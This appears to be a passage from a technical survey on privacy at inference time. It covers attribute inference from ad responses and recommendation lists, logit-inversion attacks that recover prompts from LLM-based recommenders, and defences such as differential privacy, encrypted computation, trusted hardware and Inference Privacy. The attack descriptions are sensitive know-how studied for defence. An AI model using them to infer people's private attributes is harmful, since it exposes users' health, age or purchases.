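Li's simulation, published in June 2026, measures how much an advertiser could learn by repeating this. The advertiser runs 160 campaigns on various topics, aimed at different audiences among 8,000 artificial users, some of whom have a private interest in health. Users in a target audience may not see the ad, and most who see it do nothing, so the advertiser sees only about one response per user on average. Li measures success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random person with the health interest above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack's AUC rose from 0.53 after the first few campaigns to 0.64 after all 160. It reached 70% confidence about whether a user had the interest for only 17% of users. The leak is small in this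 simulation, and its size depends on response rates that Li chose.

Narrower targeting didn't help the simulated advertiser. Campaigns with one targeting condition gave an AUC of 0.63, while those with three gave 0.50 because too few people saw or responded to them.

Li also tested ways of hiding the responses. Showing names only for some types of response reduced the AUC to 0.58, and withholding names at random reduced it to 0.59. Showing names only when a campaign had enough responses made no difference, because most campaigns passed the threshold. Giving the advertiser only totals necessarily reduced the AUC to 0.50, because the attack needs names. Korolova's attack used only totals, so a platform that hides names also has to prevent campaigns aimed at one person. Kieserman and colleagues recommend turning off comments and reactions on ads by default. Advertisers would lose some engagement,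 but the ads would be just as relevant.

### What recommendation lists give away

*You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes how to infer a person's purchases from public lists such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". These lists combine the choices of thousands of people and look the same to everyone, but they change when someone buys something. An attacker who knows some of the books a person owns can watch the lists attached to those books. If the same new title appears or rises on several of the lists at once, the person has probably just bought it. The method works best with obscure books, since few other people could have caused the change.

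On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the attack could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or 6 with 90%. In a simulated shop built from Netflix ratings, it inferred 4.5% of active users' transactions with 90% accuracy. The person at risk is the user whose activity changed the list, who may never see it.

A recommendation list can reveal personal attributes of the user it was made for. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) try to infer attributes such as age, gender and occupation from a list that a user has shared, for example on social media. In their most developed version, the attacker also has the viewing histories and attributes of some other users, runs those histories through several known recommenders, and keeps the recommender whose lists best match the real system's. The attacker uses this substitute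 to find items similar to those on the victim's list, which gives a classifier more evidence. Zhang and Liu report headline accuracies of 76% and 65%. As with the Facebook ads, the privacy loss depends on how often the attacker would have been right without the list.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders put the user's profile (age, gender, and titles they liked or disliked) into a prompt and ask a language model whether the user would enjoy a particular film. The model's "Yes" or "No" reveals almost nothing about the prompt, but the logits behind that answer, like those in the previous section, can reveal much more.

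*Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who intercepts the logits passed from the language model to the rest of the recommender. The attacker can also send the system many invented profiles and train an inverter on the resulting logits. The inverter generates several possible prompts from the victim's logits. The attacker runs each one through the recommender and keeps the prompt whose logits are closest to the intercepted ones.

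The researchers trained inverters on 1.5 million artificial prompts about films and another 1.5 million about books. They then attacked two recommenders: TallRec, which describes items only by their titles, and CoLLM, which adds embeddings from a conventional recommender.

| Recommender | Titles recovered | Age and gender both exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| CoLLM, films | 51.3% | 50.1% |
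| TallRec, books | 34.6% | 83.4% |
| CoLLM, books | 26.1% | 28.3% |

The attack recovered nearly 65% of titles and 87% of ages and genders at best, and only in one of the four combinations. The attacker also had an advantage in that test, because 96% of its film titles had appeared in the inverter's training data. For books the figure was 83%, and the attack almost never recovered titles longer than 20 tokens. Success fell by about a fifth to a quarter as the number of titles in a prompt rose from 3 to 11. Inverters trained on general prompts recovered almost no titles and no complete age and gender pairs.

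Where a dataset had no ages or genders, Wang and colleagues assigned them at random, with ages from 18 to 65. An attacker couldn't work out a random age from someone's taste in books, and a blind guess at both values would be right about once in 96 tries. Recovering them therefore shows that the logits preserve information from the prompt, but it doesn't show that an attacker could work out a real person's age from their recommendations.

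Someone who sees only the displayed films can't carry out this attack. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) notes that outsiders in practice may see only the top few recommended items, without scores. A company can therefore block the attack by keeping the logits inside the system that builds the list, without making the recommendations worse. Damaging the recommender doesn't stop the attack, which still recovered 63% of film titles when Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted TallRec's training data.

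### What defences cost in relevance

Even if the logits are hidden, someone can still draw conclusions about a user from the list of recommended items. To prevent that, the recommender has to choose items in a way that depends less on the private attribute. Most conventional recommenders represent each user by an embedding and recommend items whose embeddings match that embedding. Developers can try to remove private attributes such as gender from the user embeddings.

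Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, compared four ways of doing this on data about films, music and short videos:

- Adding random noise to the embeddings.
- Attribute unlearning, which adjusts the finished embeddings to make groups such as men and women harder to tell apart.
- Adversarial training, which trains the recommender against a simulated attacker.
- RAID, their own method, which moves the groups towards a shared distribution during training while keeping individual users spread out, so that the system can still distinguish their tastes.

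The table shows the average relative reduction in two measures. The first is the attacker's balanced accuracy, which measures privacy and gives each group equal weight. The second is NDCG, which measures relevance and is higher when an item the user really chose appears near the top of the list. A good defence causes a large reduction in the attacker's accuracy and a small reduction in NDCG.

| Defence | Reduction in attacker's accuracy | Reduction in relevance |
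|---|---|---|
| Noise | 19% | 59% |
| Attribute unlearning | 22% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 15% |
| RAID | 29% | 6% |

Adding noise harms recommendations the most because it blurs everything in the embedding, including tastes unrelated to gender. More selective methods do less harm, but their results vary. With one film recommender, RAID reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender from 75% to 50%, which is no better than chance, and lowered the relevance of recommendations by 13%. With one music recommender, it reduced accuracy only from 73% to 64%. Adversarial training sometimes helped the attacker, whose accuracy rose from 72% to 98% with another music recommender.

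Feng and colleagues tested attackers who see the user embeddings, which contain more detail than a displayed list. If the system builds the list only from the user's embedding and public facts about the items, the list can't reveal more about gender than the embedding does. Removing gender information from the embedding should therefore protect the list too, provided the information is gone and the tested attackers didn't just fail to find it.

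These selective methods protect only the attributes that the developer chooses, and the developer needs to know those attributes for many users to hide them. A service that wants to conceal its users' political views would first have to collect or infer them. Some loss of relevance is also unavoidable when an attribute affects taste. If retired people book more river cruises, a system whose ads give no hint of who is retired has to show cruise ads to retired people and everyone else equally often.

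## How protecting outputs differs from protecting collection, training and computation

A recommender that hides its users' gender from onlookers has to change the list it shows. Most privacy technology works earlier, protecting people's data when an organisation collects it, when a developer trains a model on it, or while a computer runs the model. The table compares these stages with the release of an answer.

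| Stage | What the method protects | From whom | Main methods | Guarantee for a released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Each person's record | The organisation that collects it | Noise added on the person's own device | Covers any output computed only from the noisy record |
| Training | Records in the training set | Anyone who uses or copies the model | Noise added during training (DP-SGD) | Covers the training records, but not the input |
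| Computation | The input while the model runs | Whoever operates the computers | Encryption, splitting data between servers, trusted hardware | None |
| Release | The input | Whoever sees the answer | Coarser or noisier answers | Limits what the answer reveals about the input |

### Noise that averages out over a crowd

Local differential privacy protects people from the organisation that collects their data. Each person's device runs a randomised procedure, R, on the record and sends only the result. The guarantee requires that, for any two possible records x and x′ and any result w,

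Pr[R(x) = w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) = w].

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) treats privacy at collection as ordinary differential privacy for a database that contains one person. Changing that person's record can produce any other one-person database, so the guarantee has to cover every pair of possible records.

The oldest such method is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes a version in which each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. On average, half of all answers are truthful and half of the random ones happen to be right, so an answer matches the truth with probability 3/4. These are the same odds as in the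 earlier example of a noisy insulin recommendation, so ε is again ln 3, or about 1.1. *Locally Differentially Private Minimum Finding* (2019) gives the probability of a correct answer for other values of ε as e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Suppose an app company asks 10,000 users whether they have diabetes, and 1,000 of them do. About 750 of those 1,000 say "yes", and so do about 2,250 of the other 9,000, which makes 3,000 in total, or 30%. The company can correct for the coins. If the true rate is π, the expected share of "yes" answers is

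0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π.

Doubling the observed share and subtracting 0.5 gives 2 × 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10, the true rate. In practice, chance makes the estimate slightly wrong. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of the error, is 0.9 percentage points here and at most 1 point for any true rate. If everyone answered truthfully, it would be 0.3 points, so the company needs about nine times as many respondents to get the same precision.

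The company learns little about any one user because a quarter of all answers are wrong. A "yes" raises the probability that a user has diabetes from 10% to only 25%.

If users trusted the company with their true answers, it could add noise just once, to the total it publishes. At the same ε, the published number of users with diabetes would typically be off by about one, compared with about 87 when every user adds noise. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright's *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* proves that this loss is largely unavoidable, because no locally private survey method improves on randomised response by more than a constant factor. It also shows that, at small ε, the effective sample size is proportional to ε², so halving ε reduces accuracy about as much as losing three-quarters of the respondents.

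Apple uses noisy answers to learn which prompts are popular in Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. It checks whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on the devices of users who have opted in, and each device sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the amount of noise so that it can't detect a term until hundreds of people have used it. For longer texts such as emails, Apple sends devices the embeddings of invented messages, and each device reports, again with noise, which one is closest to the user's recent emails.

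### Why one person's prediction has no crowd

Randomised response works for surveys because the company wants to know about the group, and the errors mostly cancel out. The insulin service has to make a recommendation for one patient, and other patients' recommendations can't correct it if it's wrong.

The service could draw 11 noisy answers for the same patient and release the majority answer. That answer would be right about 97% of the time, but anyone who saw it would learn the correct answer just as often, so ε would rise from 1.1 to about 3.3. If the service released all 11 answers, ε could reach 12, because privacy budgets add up when a procedure runs repeatedly on the same record.

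No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose one patient needs insulin, another doesn't, and the released recommendation is right with probability at least c for each. The service recommends insulin to the first patient with probability at least c, and to the second with probability at most 1 − c. The guarantee requires c ≤ e^ε(1 − c), so c can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 75% at ε = 1.1. A service that is right 99% of the time for both patients needs an ε of at least 4.6, at which the first patient can be 99 times as likely as the second to be recommended insulin.

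### Adding noise before the model sees the input

Noise added on the patient's device can still protect a prediction, provided the model receives only the noisy record. The prediction then has the same guarantee as the noisy record, because later processing can't weaken differential privacy.

The proof takes one line. Let f be the model and S any set of outputs, and let T be the set of noisy records for which f gives an output in S. The output falls in S exactly when the noisy record falls in T, so

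Pr[f(R(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[R(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ T] = e^ε · Pr[f(R(x′)) ∈ S].

This argument holds for any f, whether it returns a hard label, confidence scores, an embedding, every hidden state or a thousand words of text. It also holds against any future attack. Duchi and colleagues note that even mistakes by the organisation that collects the data can't undo the protection.

The guarantee fails if the model also has access to the true record, such as through a stored account history. It weakens if the device adds fresh noise for every query, because the recipient can combine the results. A device can avoid this by creating one noisy record and reusing it, but then any errors in that record affect every answer.

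The main drawback of randomising data on the user's device is the amount of noise. Suppose a health record consists of ten yes-or-no facts. Two records can differ in all ten, so the facts must share the privacy budget. With a total ε of 1.1, each fact gets 0.11, and the device reports it correctly only 53% of the time. A recommendation that depended on one fact would be little better than a coin toss. If the patient trusted the service, it could use her true record and randomise only the final recommendation, which would then be right 75% of the time at the same total ε.

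Numeric inputs are also hard to hide without losing accuracy. A standard method adds Laplace noise whose average size is the range of possible values divided by ε. If body mass index can be anywhere from 15 to 50, the average error at ε = 1.1 is about 32, nearly the whole range. The service might receive a value of 57 for a patient whose real index is 25.

By 2020, few researchers had used differential privacy at the inference stage. According to Mireshghallah and colleagues, the main reason was that a worst-case guarantee needs strong noise in every part of the input, and a model trained on clean data performs badly on noisy inputs. Tian and Tandon therefore require similar outputs only for inputs within a chosen distance of each other.

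### What private training covers

Developers usually train a neural network on one batch of records at a time, adjusting its parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. For each record, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how to change the parameters to improve the model's answer for that record. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch, so an unusual record can have a large effect.

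Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits that effect. It updates the model with

(1/B) · [ Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + noise ],

where B is the number of records in the batch, g_i is the gradient for record i, ‖g_i‖ is its length and C is the maximum length allowed. If C is 1, the algorithm divides a gradient of length 5 by five and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. This step, called clipping, ensures that no record adds more than C to the total. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular record was in the batch. Every update uses some of the privacy budget, and the developer keeps track of the total. The training records themselves stay unchanged, as *LLM-CEG* (2026), a paper on privacy audits of language models, points out.

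Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an ε of at most 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close copies, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised some text.

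This protection made the model less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of TriviaQA trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to individual training sequences rather than to people. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the bound on ε grows with each copy, so the bound could reach 14 for a passage that appears seven times.

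This guarantee covers training records but not a new user's input. Training turns a dataset D into parameters θ, and the model then computes an answer f(x; θ) from a new input x. The answer depends on D only through θ, so by the argument about later processing, it reveals little about any one training record. But x enters the calculation after training has finished, and nobody has added noise to it.

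For example, noise during training might make the insulin model switch its recommendation at a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 32. That shift helps hide who was in the training data, but the model still compares a new patient's exact index with the threshold, so the onlooker's search works as before.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* reports an experiment that confirms this. Researchers used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2 Small on 8,000 short texts, with ε set to 2, 4 or 8. They then tried to match hidden states from the model's sixth layer to 1,500 texts not used in fine-tuning. The closest match was always the right text for all three values of ε.

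### Computing on data the operator can't read

Encrypted data normally has to be decrypted before a computer can use it, but homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that is still encrypted. The user's device encrypts the input, the server runs the model on the encrypted input, and the device decrypts the answer. The server's operator sees neither the input nor the answer.

Homomorphic encryption is slow. In their 2020 survey, Mireshghallah and colleagues put it at least 100 times slower than ordinary computation. It also can't directly compute some of the functions in a neural network, so developers replace them with approximations built from addition and multiplication. Faster systems have appeared since, but Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, still consider the overhead prohibitive for large language models in the cloud.

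Secure multiparty computation divides the work between servers that must keep their data from one another. Suppose a patient's body mass index is 34. Her device picks a random number, 81, and sends it to one server and −47 to another. The two numbers add up to 34, but neither server has both. If the model multiplies body mass index by 3, the servers get 243 and −141, which add up to 102, or 3 × 34. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that each number on its own looks completely random. The input stays secret as long as at least one server is honest. Each server can add numbers and multiply them by known weights on its own, but the servers must exchange messages for most other steps, which makes large models slow.

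### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the operating system and the operator. The chip also encrypts the environment's memory. Before sending any data, the user's device can check which program is running there, a step called remote attestation. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the program, and the device compares it with the fingerprint of the version the user trusts. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these environments use ordinary processors, which run language models much more slowly than graphics processors (GPUs) do. Nvidia sells a GPU with similar protection, but the paper says that its specifications are scarce and that it may defend less well against physical attacks.

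Two systems from 2026 get around the speed problem by sending only the heaviest calculations, multiplications by the model's weights, to an ordinary GPU. The protected part of the computer holds the prompt as a table of numbers, E. It adds a random table, M, to disguise E, and the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W:

(E + M)W = EW + MW.

The protected part then subtracts MW, which leaves the correct result. It does this for every layer and handles the other steps itself.

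Talaria, the system designed by Huang and colleagues, gives exactly the same answers as the original model. In their tests, attackers recovered more than 97.5% of tokens from the undisguised numbers and an average of 1.3% from the disguised ones. However, Talaria builds each M from a fixed set of rows that the operator also knows, and the set has fewer rows than an embedding has numbers. As a result, some weighted sums of the numbers in E stay the same when Talaria adds M, so the operator can calculate them. An attack designed to use those sums might recover more tokens.

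SpliTEE, by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, chooses the noise M according to the rules of differential privacy. An attacker recovered almost 80% of the prompt from the data the GPU received when there was no noise, but did no better than guessing common tokens once it was added. The system was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model on the protected processor.

Both systems assume that the operator follows the protocol and doesn't use side channels, such as timing or memory-access patterns, to spy on the protected part. Talaria's operator also sees how long the prompt and the answer are.

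### Why the exact answer still leaks

Noise protects an input from the recipient of an answer only if some of the noise remains in the answer. SpliTEE adds differentially private noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, but the protected part of the computer subtracts that noise before producing an answer. The answers therefore have no differential privacy and match an ordinary model's, apart from tiny rounding errors.

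The same applies to encrypted computation, which guarantees that the parties learn nothing except the results they are entitled to receive. It does not limit what those results reveal, so it would not have stopped the bank from working out its customer's deposit.

An exposed answer can also reveal information about a hidden prompt. Huang and colleagues describe earlier systems that kept the prompt in trusted hardware but generated the answer on the provider's ordinary machines, where the provider could read it and infer what the user had asked. Talaria keeps both the prompt and the answer in trusted hardware and sends the answer to the user over an encrypted connection.

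### Matching the protection to the threat

If a user distrusts only the provider, protecting the computation is enough. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about her illness and is the only one who reads the reply needs an exact answer that the provider can't see. Of the three methods for protecting computation, trusted hardware is the most practical for large language models. The other two, homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, avoid relying on a chip maker but suit smaller models.

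Encryption doesn't help if the provider is trustworthy but the recipient isn't. Suppose a hospital runs the insulin model on its own servers and sends the recommendation to an insurer. The hospital already has the patient's record, so to protect it from the insurer, it has to change what it sends, for instance by releasing a label without scores or adding noise. DP-SGD would be worth adding only if the hospital also wanted to protect the patients whose records it used for training.

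When neither the provider nor the recipient can be trusted, a patient's device can add noise to her record before sending it. This protects her from everyone but makes the answer much less accurate. The alternative is to protect both the computation and the output. Trusted hardware can run the model on her exact record, then round the answer or add noise to it before releasing it. The provider never sees the record, and the recipient gets only the altered answer. This usually needs much less noise, because the noise has to disguise a single answer instead of a whole record. The patient's device can use remote attestation to check that the program alters the answer before release. The program also has to generate the noise itself and keep it secret, because a provider who knew the noise could subtract it from the answer.

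## Adding noise to hide nearby inputs

Under local differential privacy at ε = 1.1, the patient's device had to add noise averaging 32 points to her body mass index. But she may only want to stop an onlooker from telling her index of 34 apart from 32 or 36. The device can then scale the noise to a gap of 2 points instead of the full range of 35, which reduces the average noise to 1.8 points.

Suppose the service recommends insulin above an index of 32. The noise pushes an index of 34 below the threshold one time in six, and an index of 42 about one time in 500. With randomised response, every patient had a one-in-four chance of a wrong recommendation. However, the noise gives weaker protection when two patients' indices are further apart. The probability of any result can change by a factor of 3 for every two points of difference, so a noisy index can be 3 times as likely for a patient at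 34 as for one at 32, and 243 times as likely as for one at 24.

### Inference Privacy

Tian and Tandon define a guarantee of this kind, which they call Inference Privacy, for trained models that answer queries. The designer chooses a way to measure the distance d between two inputs, and a privacy radius r. Let M be the whole randomised procedure that turns an input into a released output. M satisfies Inference Privacy if, for every set S of outputs and any two inputs x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r,

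Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

If r is infinite, the condition covers every pair of inputs and becomes local differential privacy. As before, later processing can't weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee also gives some protection to inputs further apart than r, provided a chain of other inputs connects them. If it takes h steps of length r or less to get from x to x′, applying the condition at each step gives

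Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(hε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ(e^(hε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The privacy budget therefore grows in proportion to the distance, while the allowance δ grows exponentially.

Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues had already published the same condition, under the name "reconstruction privacy", in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (2023). They wanted to protect people whose devices send a compressed version of a photograph to a server for classification.

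### Is it more general than metric differential privacy?

An older guarantee, metric differential privacy, makes the permitted change in probabilities grow smoothly with distance. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, applied it to a person in Paris who wants an app to suggest nearby restaurants without learning exactly where she is. Under local differential privacy, her phone would have to send a location that was almost as likely to come from someone in London, so the app couldn't help her. They require instead that

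Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where ε is now a budget per unit of distance. At 1.1 per kilometre, a reported location can be 3 times as likely from one place as from another a kilometre away, and about 59,000 times as likely if the places are ten kilometres apart. The phone can meet this condition by moving the reported location in a random direction, by a random distance that averages 2/ε, or 1.8 kilometres.

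Metric differential privacy can use any distance measure. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) explains that ordinary differential privacy is the case in which the distance between two databases is the number of records that differ. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also applied the metric version to text and images. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) argues that the metric version preserves more useful information than standard local methods when a statistic depends on how far apart the values are.

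Inference Privacy is a weaker requirement than metric differential privacy, so more procedures satisfy it. Tian and Tandon call it "a more robust generalization" of metric differential privacy, but it is more general only in this sense. Any procedure with a metric budget of ε/r per unit of distance satisfies Inference Privacy with budget ε at radius r, but the reverse isn't true. For example, randomised response on the insulin recommendation satisfies Inference Privacy with ε = 1.1 at any radius. Yet it can make a result 3 times as likely at an index of 32.1 as at 31.9, while a metric budget of 1.1 per two points would allow a factor of only 1.12.

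The difference between Inference Privacy and metric differential privacy matters most for yes-or-no facts. Suppose a record stores HIV status as 0 or 1, and the designer sets r at 0.5. Two records with different HIV statuses are at least 1 apart, and no chain of steps of length r or less connects them, so a system could reveal every patient's status and still satisfy Inference Privacy. Metric differential privacy would limit what the system reveals, because its guarantee applies to records at any distance.

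When δ = 0, Inference Privacy is a special case of metric differential privacy. The metric in this case is the smallest number of steps, each no longer than r, needed to get from one input to the other, or infinity if no such path exists. Under this metric, inputs within r of each other are one step apart, and the two definitions are equivalent.

### From a radius to an amount of noise

The amount of noise needed depends on how much a small change in the input can change the output. A model's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the change in input. If L is 3, inputs that are 0.1 apart give outputs that are at most 0.3 apart. In general, inputs within r of each other give outputs within Lr of each other.

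One method adds Laplace noise of scale b to each number in the model's output f(x). The probability density at distance t from the true value is proportional to e^(−t/b). For any released output y, the density under x divided by the density under x′ is therefore

exp( Σ (|y_i − f_i(x′)| − |y_i − f_i(x)|) / b ) ≤ exp( Σ |f_i(x) − f_i(x′)| / b ) ≤ e^(Lr/b).

The first inequality holds because the distances from y to two points can't differ by more than the distance between the points. The second follows from the definition of L, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. Setting b = Lr/ε makes the bound e^ε, so this procedure satisfies Inference Privacy with δ = 0.

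Gaussian noise is often a better choice when an input contains many numbers, because designers can use Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). For example, changing each of 3,072 numbers by 0.0018 produces a Euclidean distance of 0.1 but a sum of differences of 5.5. The drawback is that rare values of Gaussian noise can push the ratio of densities above e^ε, so the guarantee needs a δ greater than zero. Tian and Tandon use a classical formula for the variance:

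σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Lr)²/ε².

A designer can add noise to the input or to the output. With input noise, L is 1 for any model, because the noise is added before the model runs. With output noise, the designer needs the model's own L, which is impractical to compute exactly for a large network. Designers use an upper bound instead, but it can be enormous. If each of 18 layers could double a difference, the bound would be 2^18, or about 262,000. Tian and Tandon couldn't usefully add output noise to their ordinary network because its L was too large, so they used a 1-Lipschitz network, which limits each layer so that L is at most 1.

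With r = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and L = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.48 for both kinds of noise. But a small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, while a ten-class classifier outputs only ten scores, so the noise typically has a total length of 27 on the input and 1.5 on the scores.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

Tian and Tandon tested these settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in its ordinary form and in a version tuned on noisy images. The table shows accuracy at ε = 1, averaged over 15 tests. At r = 0.001 there is so little noise that accuracy is close to normal.

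| Network and noise | CIFAR-10, r = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, r = 0.001 | CIFAR-100, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, input noise | 94.96% | 26.85% | 79.22% | 5.83% |
| Tuned on noisy images, input noise | 93.32% | 67.32% | 75.59% | 25.54% |
| 1-Lipschitz, input noise | 71.57% | 12.47% | 45.77% | 3.36% |
| 1-Lipschitz, output noise | 71.62% | 60.59% | 45.75% | 28.04% |

On CIFAR-10, noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 68 percentage points. Tuning reduced the drop to 26 points, and output noise lowered the 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy by only 11. However, that network was 23 points less accurate than the ordinary one before noise was added, because limiting L also limits what a network can learn. The tuned network was therefore the most accurate on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.1. On CIFAR-100, the 1-Lipschitz network with output noise was slightly more accurate,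 and it was also the most accurate on CIFAR-10 when the noise was stronger.

The amount of noise depends on r and ε only through the ratio r/ε. A radius of 0.01 with ε = 0.1 requires the same noise as a radius of 0.1 with ε = 1, and the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same in both cases (26.72% and 26.85%). At r = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, which requires ten times as much noise, none of the networks exceeded 16% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

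### How little a radius of 0.1 covers

Despite these losses in accuracy, the noise hides only very small changes to the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 0.0018 produces a distance of 0.1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so each value changes by less than half of one level, which is too small to see.

Suppose an attacker sees the noisy version of a photograph at σ = 0.48 and knows that the original is one of two equally likely candidates a distance D apart. The attacker's best possible guess is right with probability Φ(D/2σ), which increases with D. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below t.

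| Distance between the photographs | Average change per pixel value, in brightness levels | Attacker's chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 5 | 85% |
| 2 | 9 | 98% |
| 10 | 46 | Almost 100% |

The noise works well within the radius, where the attacker does barely better than chance. But an attacker could usually distinguish two photographs that look almost the same to a person. Medical details can make the distance between photographs much larger. A dark mole that covers six by six pixels and changes their values by 0.5 produces a distance of 5.2, or 52 times the radius.

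These figures are upper limits for someone who sees only the model's answer, because later processing can't add information and a 1-Lipschitz network can't move two outputs further apart than their inputs. An ordinary classifier also discards most of the picture, so its scores may hide the mole even though the guarantee doesn't require it. Tian and Tandon measured accuracy but did not try to reconstruct photographs, so their results don't show how much the noise hinders a real attack.

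The formal guarantee stops being useful at even shorter distances. Extending it from a distance of 0.1 to 10 raises ε from 1 to 100, which allows a result to be e^100 times as likely with one input as with the other. δ also grows, and at distances above 1.2 it exceeds 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. To protect photographs 10 apart at ε = 1, the formula would require noise with a standard deviation of 48, even though each pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

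Side information can also defeat protection that covers only nearby inputs. Andrés and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. Any useful list of local restaurants reveals the city, which in most cases identifies the airport. If an insurer knows from two conflicting documents that a patient's body mass index is either 25 or 40, noise that averages 1.8 points would hardly hide which is correct.

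### Choosing what counts as near

The right distance measure depends on what a person wants to hide. Tian and Tandon compare the words "uninformed", "uneducated" and "uniformed". If distance is the number of changed letters, "uninformed" is close to "uniformed" and far from "uneducated", even though only "uneducated" is similar in meaning. Noise based on spelling would do little to hide what someone wrote about.

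Pixel distance has a similar weakness, because moving a camera slightly can change almost every pixel without changing what the photograph shows. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested distances between embeddings, which place photographs with similar content close together. But the choice of embedding then determines what stays private. With embeddings from a face recognition model, a small radius would help hide which photograph a person used, but not who the person is.

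The meaning of ε also depends on the unit of distance. Andrés and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026), a paper on protecting the information that a language model retrieves, states that designers must specify the distance measure and its scale along with ε. In a health record, storing age in months rather than years makes a one-year difference 12 times as large, which weakens the protection of age unless the designer increases the noise.

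### The Gaussian formula at large privacy budgets

Tian and Tandon also report results at ε = 10, but the classical Gaussian formula is proved only for small ε. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) states it for ε below 1 and shows why it can't hold for all larger values. The logarithm of the ratio of densities measures how strongly an output indicates one input over another. For outputs Lr apart and noise with standard deviation σ, its average is (Lr)²/2σ². The classical formula shrinks σ in proportion to 1/ε, so this average grows in proportion to ε² and eventually exceeds ε.

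Balle and Wang derived an exact condition that works for any ε:

Φ(Lr/2σ − εσ/Lr) − e^ε · Φ(−Lr/2σ − εσ/Lr) ≤ δ.

A computer can find the smallest σ that meets the privacy guarantee. For r = 0.1, L = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this σ is 0.373 instead of 0.484. The guarantee at ε = 1 therefore holds, and the networks in the accuracy tests received more noise than they needed.

At ε = 10 the formula gives too little noise. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that the formula fails above ε = 8.43 when δ is 0.00001, and listed 12 papers that had used classical formulas beyond their valid range. With r = 0.1 and L = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0485 at ε = 10, but the guarantee requires 0.0500. Under the exact condition, the smaller amount gives a δ of about 0.000023 instead of 0.00001.

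A little more noise would fix this error. The large ε is a bigger problem, because ε = 10 allows the same result to be 22,000 times as likely for one photograph as for another that looks identical. Describing the same noise as a guarantee of ε = 1 at a radius of 0.01 shows more clearly how little it protects.

### Repeated answers

When a system releases several answers about the same input with independent noise, their privacy budgets add up under Inference Privacy too, so 100 answers at ε = 1 each have a total ε of 100. Tian and Tandon show that the δ values also add up, and that the combined guarantee covers only the smallest of the answers' radii.

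The rule overstates the privacy loss for Gaussian noise. Zhao and colleagues show that m answers to the same question, each with standard deviation σ, together reveal as much as a single answer with standard deviation σ/√m. Averaging 100 answers reduces the noise in the earlier example from 0.48 to 0.048, and the exact condition then gives a total ε of about 10.4. This is much less than the rule's total of 100, but it still permits a ratio of about 33,000.

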